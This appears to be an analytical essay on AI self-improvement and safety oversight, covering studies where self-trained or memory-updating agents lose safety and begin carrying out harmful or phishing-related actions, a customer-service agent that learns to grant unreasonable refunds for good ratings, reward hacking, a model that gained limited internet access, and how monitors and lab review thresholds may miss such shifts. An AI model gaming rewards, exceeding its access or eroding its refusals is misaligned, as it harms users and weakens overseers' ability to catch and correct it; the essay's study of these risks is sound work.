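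Shao and colleagues report that safety fell even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, so reading the data would not have revealed the decline. They suggest that safety training may be too shallow to survive later changes, and that repeated rewards for completing tasks may teach a model to neglect other constraints.

These results do not show that self-training is worse for safety than other training. *SEABench* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. To separate the effect of self-training from that of fine-tuning in general, the researchers would have needed to train control models on a similar amount of human-written programming tasks. Two of the four models were base versions, which developers release before most safety training, so they had less safety behavior to lose.

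Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks related to its recent failures. On a safety test for such agents, it completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. Some of that increase could reflect greater skill, since an agent that completes more tasks will also complete more harmful ones. But the trained agent also carried out harmful instructions of a kind the original had refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

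Additional safety training repaired some of the damage. It raised the smaller base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% at the start, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. Shao and colleagues consider this insufficient, but the remaining difference of five responses is too small to distinguish from chance. Repairs pose a greater difficulty for a fast loop because each one takes time and adds another update to check.

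The largest fall in refusals came from an agent whose weights never changed. Over three rounds, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight model summarised useful strategies from its past work. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the summaries only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. Approval checks on weight updates alone would therefore miss large changes in behaviour like this one.

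Changes to memory can also cause harm suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, an agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds and then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started to associate refunds with good ratings. An evaluation at round 50 would have shown no sign of the change, although the exact rates are uncertain because the researchers tested the agent with only ten queries at a time.

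*SEABench* builds on this work and tries to identify which failures self-improvement causes. It argues that the 2025 study's comparison of average safety before and after self-improvement cannot separate the effects of self-improvement from chance or other factors. The benchmark follows agents over long series of tasks and traces safety failures to particular earlier changes. But it keeps the weights fixed, so the before-and-after comparisons by Shao and colleagues remain the more direct evidence on self-training.

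Self-modification does not always make a system less safe. AIDE²'s rewrites, for example, seem to have reduced reward hacking. Developers therefore have to measure the effects rather than assume they will be good or bad.

### Automating the safety work

If AI can speed up the updates, it might also speed up the work of making them safe. Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks, without seeing the test questions.

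Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, and they barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

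For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

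The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the humans could not. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also acknowledge that luck inflated the agents' result, which was the best of about 150 scored attempts. But luck alone can't easily explain the results on unseen benchmarks and larger models. Those results suggest that AI could find a fix within hours when there is a good test for the fault.

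Finding good methods faster gives people more to check. The agents produced far more methods than anyone could verify by rerunning them. Before training, each agent therefore had to write a short paper explaining its method and reasons, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. Reading 150 of these papers at half an hour each would take 75 hours. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked that the code followed the rules, and another monitor compared the code with the paper. These checks are fast, but a monitor based on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems.

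The method also depends on knowing what to measure. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly to avoid relying on fallible human judgement to measure success. The safety of a newly edited model is harder to measure, because the edit may have harmful side effects that no existing benchmark covers.

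AI does much worse at judging research without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. That is only about nine more correct choices than guessing would average. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results show no sign that judgement about safety research improves as models become more capable, though the test does not measure how well a model spots faults in finished work.

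*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents assemble the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, take over more of the research each time, and lead it once they outperform humans at all the relevant tasks. The paper argues that weak judgement could then leave people convinced that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The risk would grow in a fast loop because people would have less time to find an error before the next generation relied on it.

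The experiments show that automated researchers can already speed up repairs where a trustworthy test exists. The objection still applies to deciding whether the tests cover the right dangers, because people have to do that work and it has not sped up as much.

### Reviews and thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical must have them during development too. By November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, the company had rated its newest leading model High for AI self-improvement, a level none of its GPT-5.6 models had reached in July.

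The difference between the levels matters for a model that edits itself, because the edits could all happen before deployment, and a rule about release would not slow them down. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify its practices.

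In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, when it needed more time to meet its standards. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one gained limited internet access. OpenAI accepts that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

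These reviews are required between stages, not between updates, so a model that rewrote its weights every five hours could go through hundreds of versions during the research stage without another review, unless OpenAI treated each version as a new model. Monitoring partly fills that gap because it applies to whichever version is running. OpenAI says it monitors all activity by its frontier research models and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But monitoring detects harmful actions, whereas an evaluation might reveal a harmful tendency before the model acts on it.

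Evaluations can miss such tendencies, though. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, once employees started using it, failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Faster updates would leave less time to learn from use in this way.

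OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first participants and says their work will cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors already on site could start work on a new version sooner, but OpenAI has not shown how much time this saves.

### Anthropic's threshold

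Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on observations of its current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

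If the pace of progress doubles, a review that takes the same amount of time falls twice as far behind. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as of July 2026, about three months earlier. At twice the old pace, those three months would have brought as much progress as six months used to.

METR's conclusion may also become outdated quickly. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. By declaring the threshold met, Anthropic has said it expects models that speed up progress considerably, so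 it can't rely on limited capability to keep the risk low. It would need better evidence about safeguards and alignment, with less time to gather it.

### A proposal for shared limits

A company that waits for each update to pass evaluation may fall behind competitors that don't. In the example with five-day evaluations, it would make one update for every 25 of theirs. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check.

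Such limits would make development wait for oversight at certain levels of capability, no matter how fast the updates came between those levels. Setting the limits requires a measure of capability that companies can agree on. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Weight editing could create the same problem. For example, Astra's fix for looping may not have made the small model any better at predicting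 ordinary text.
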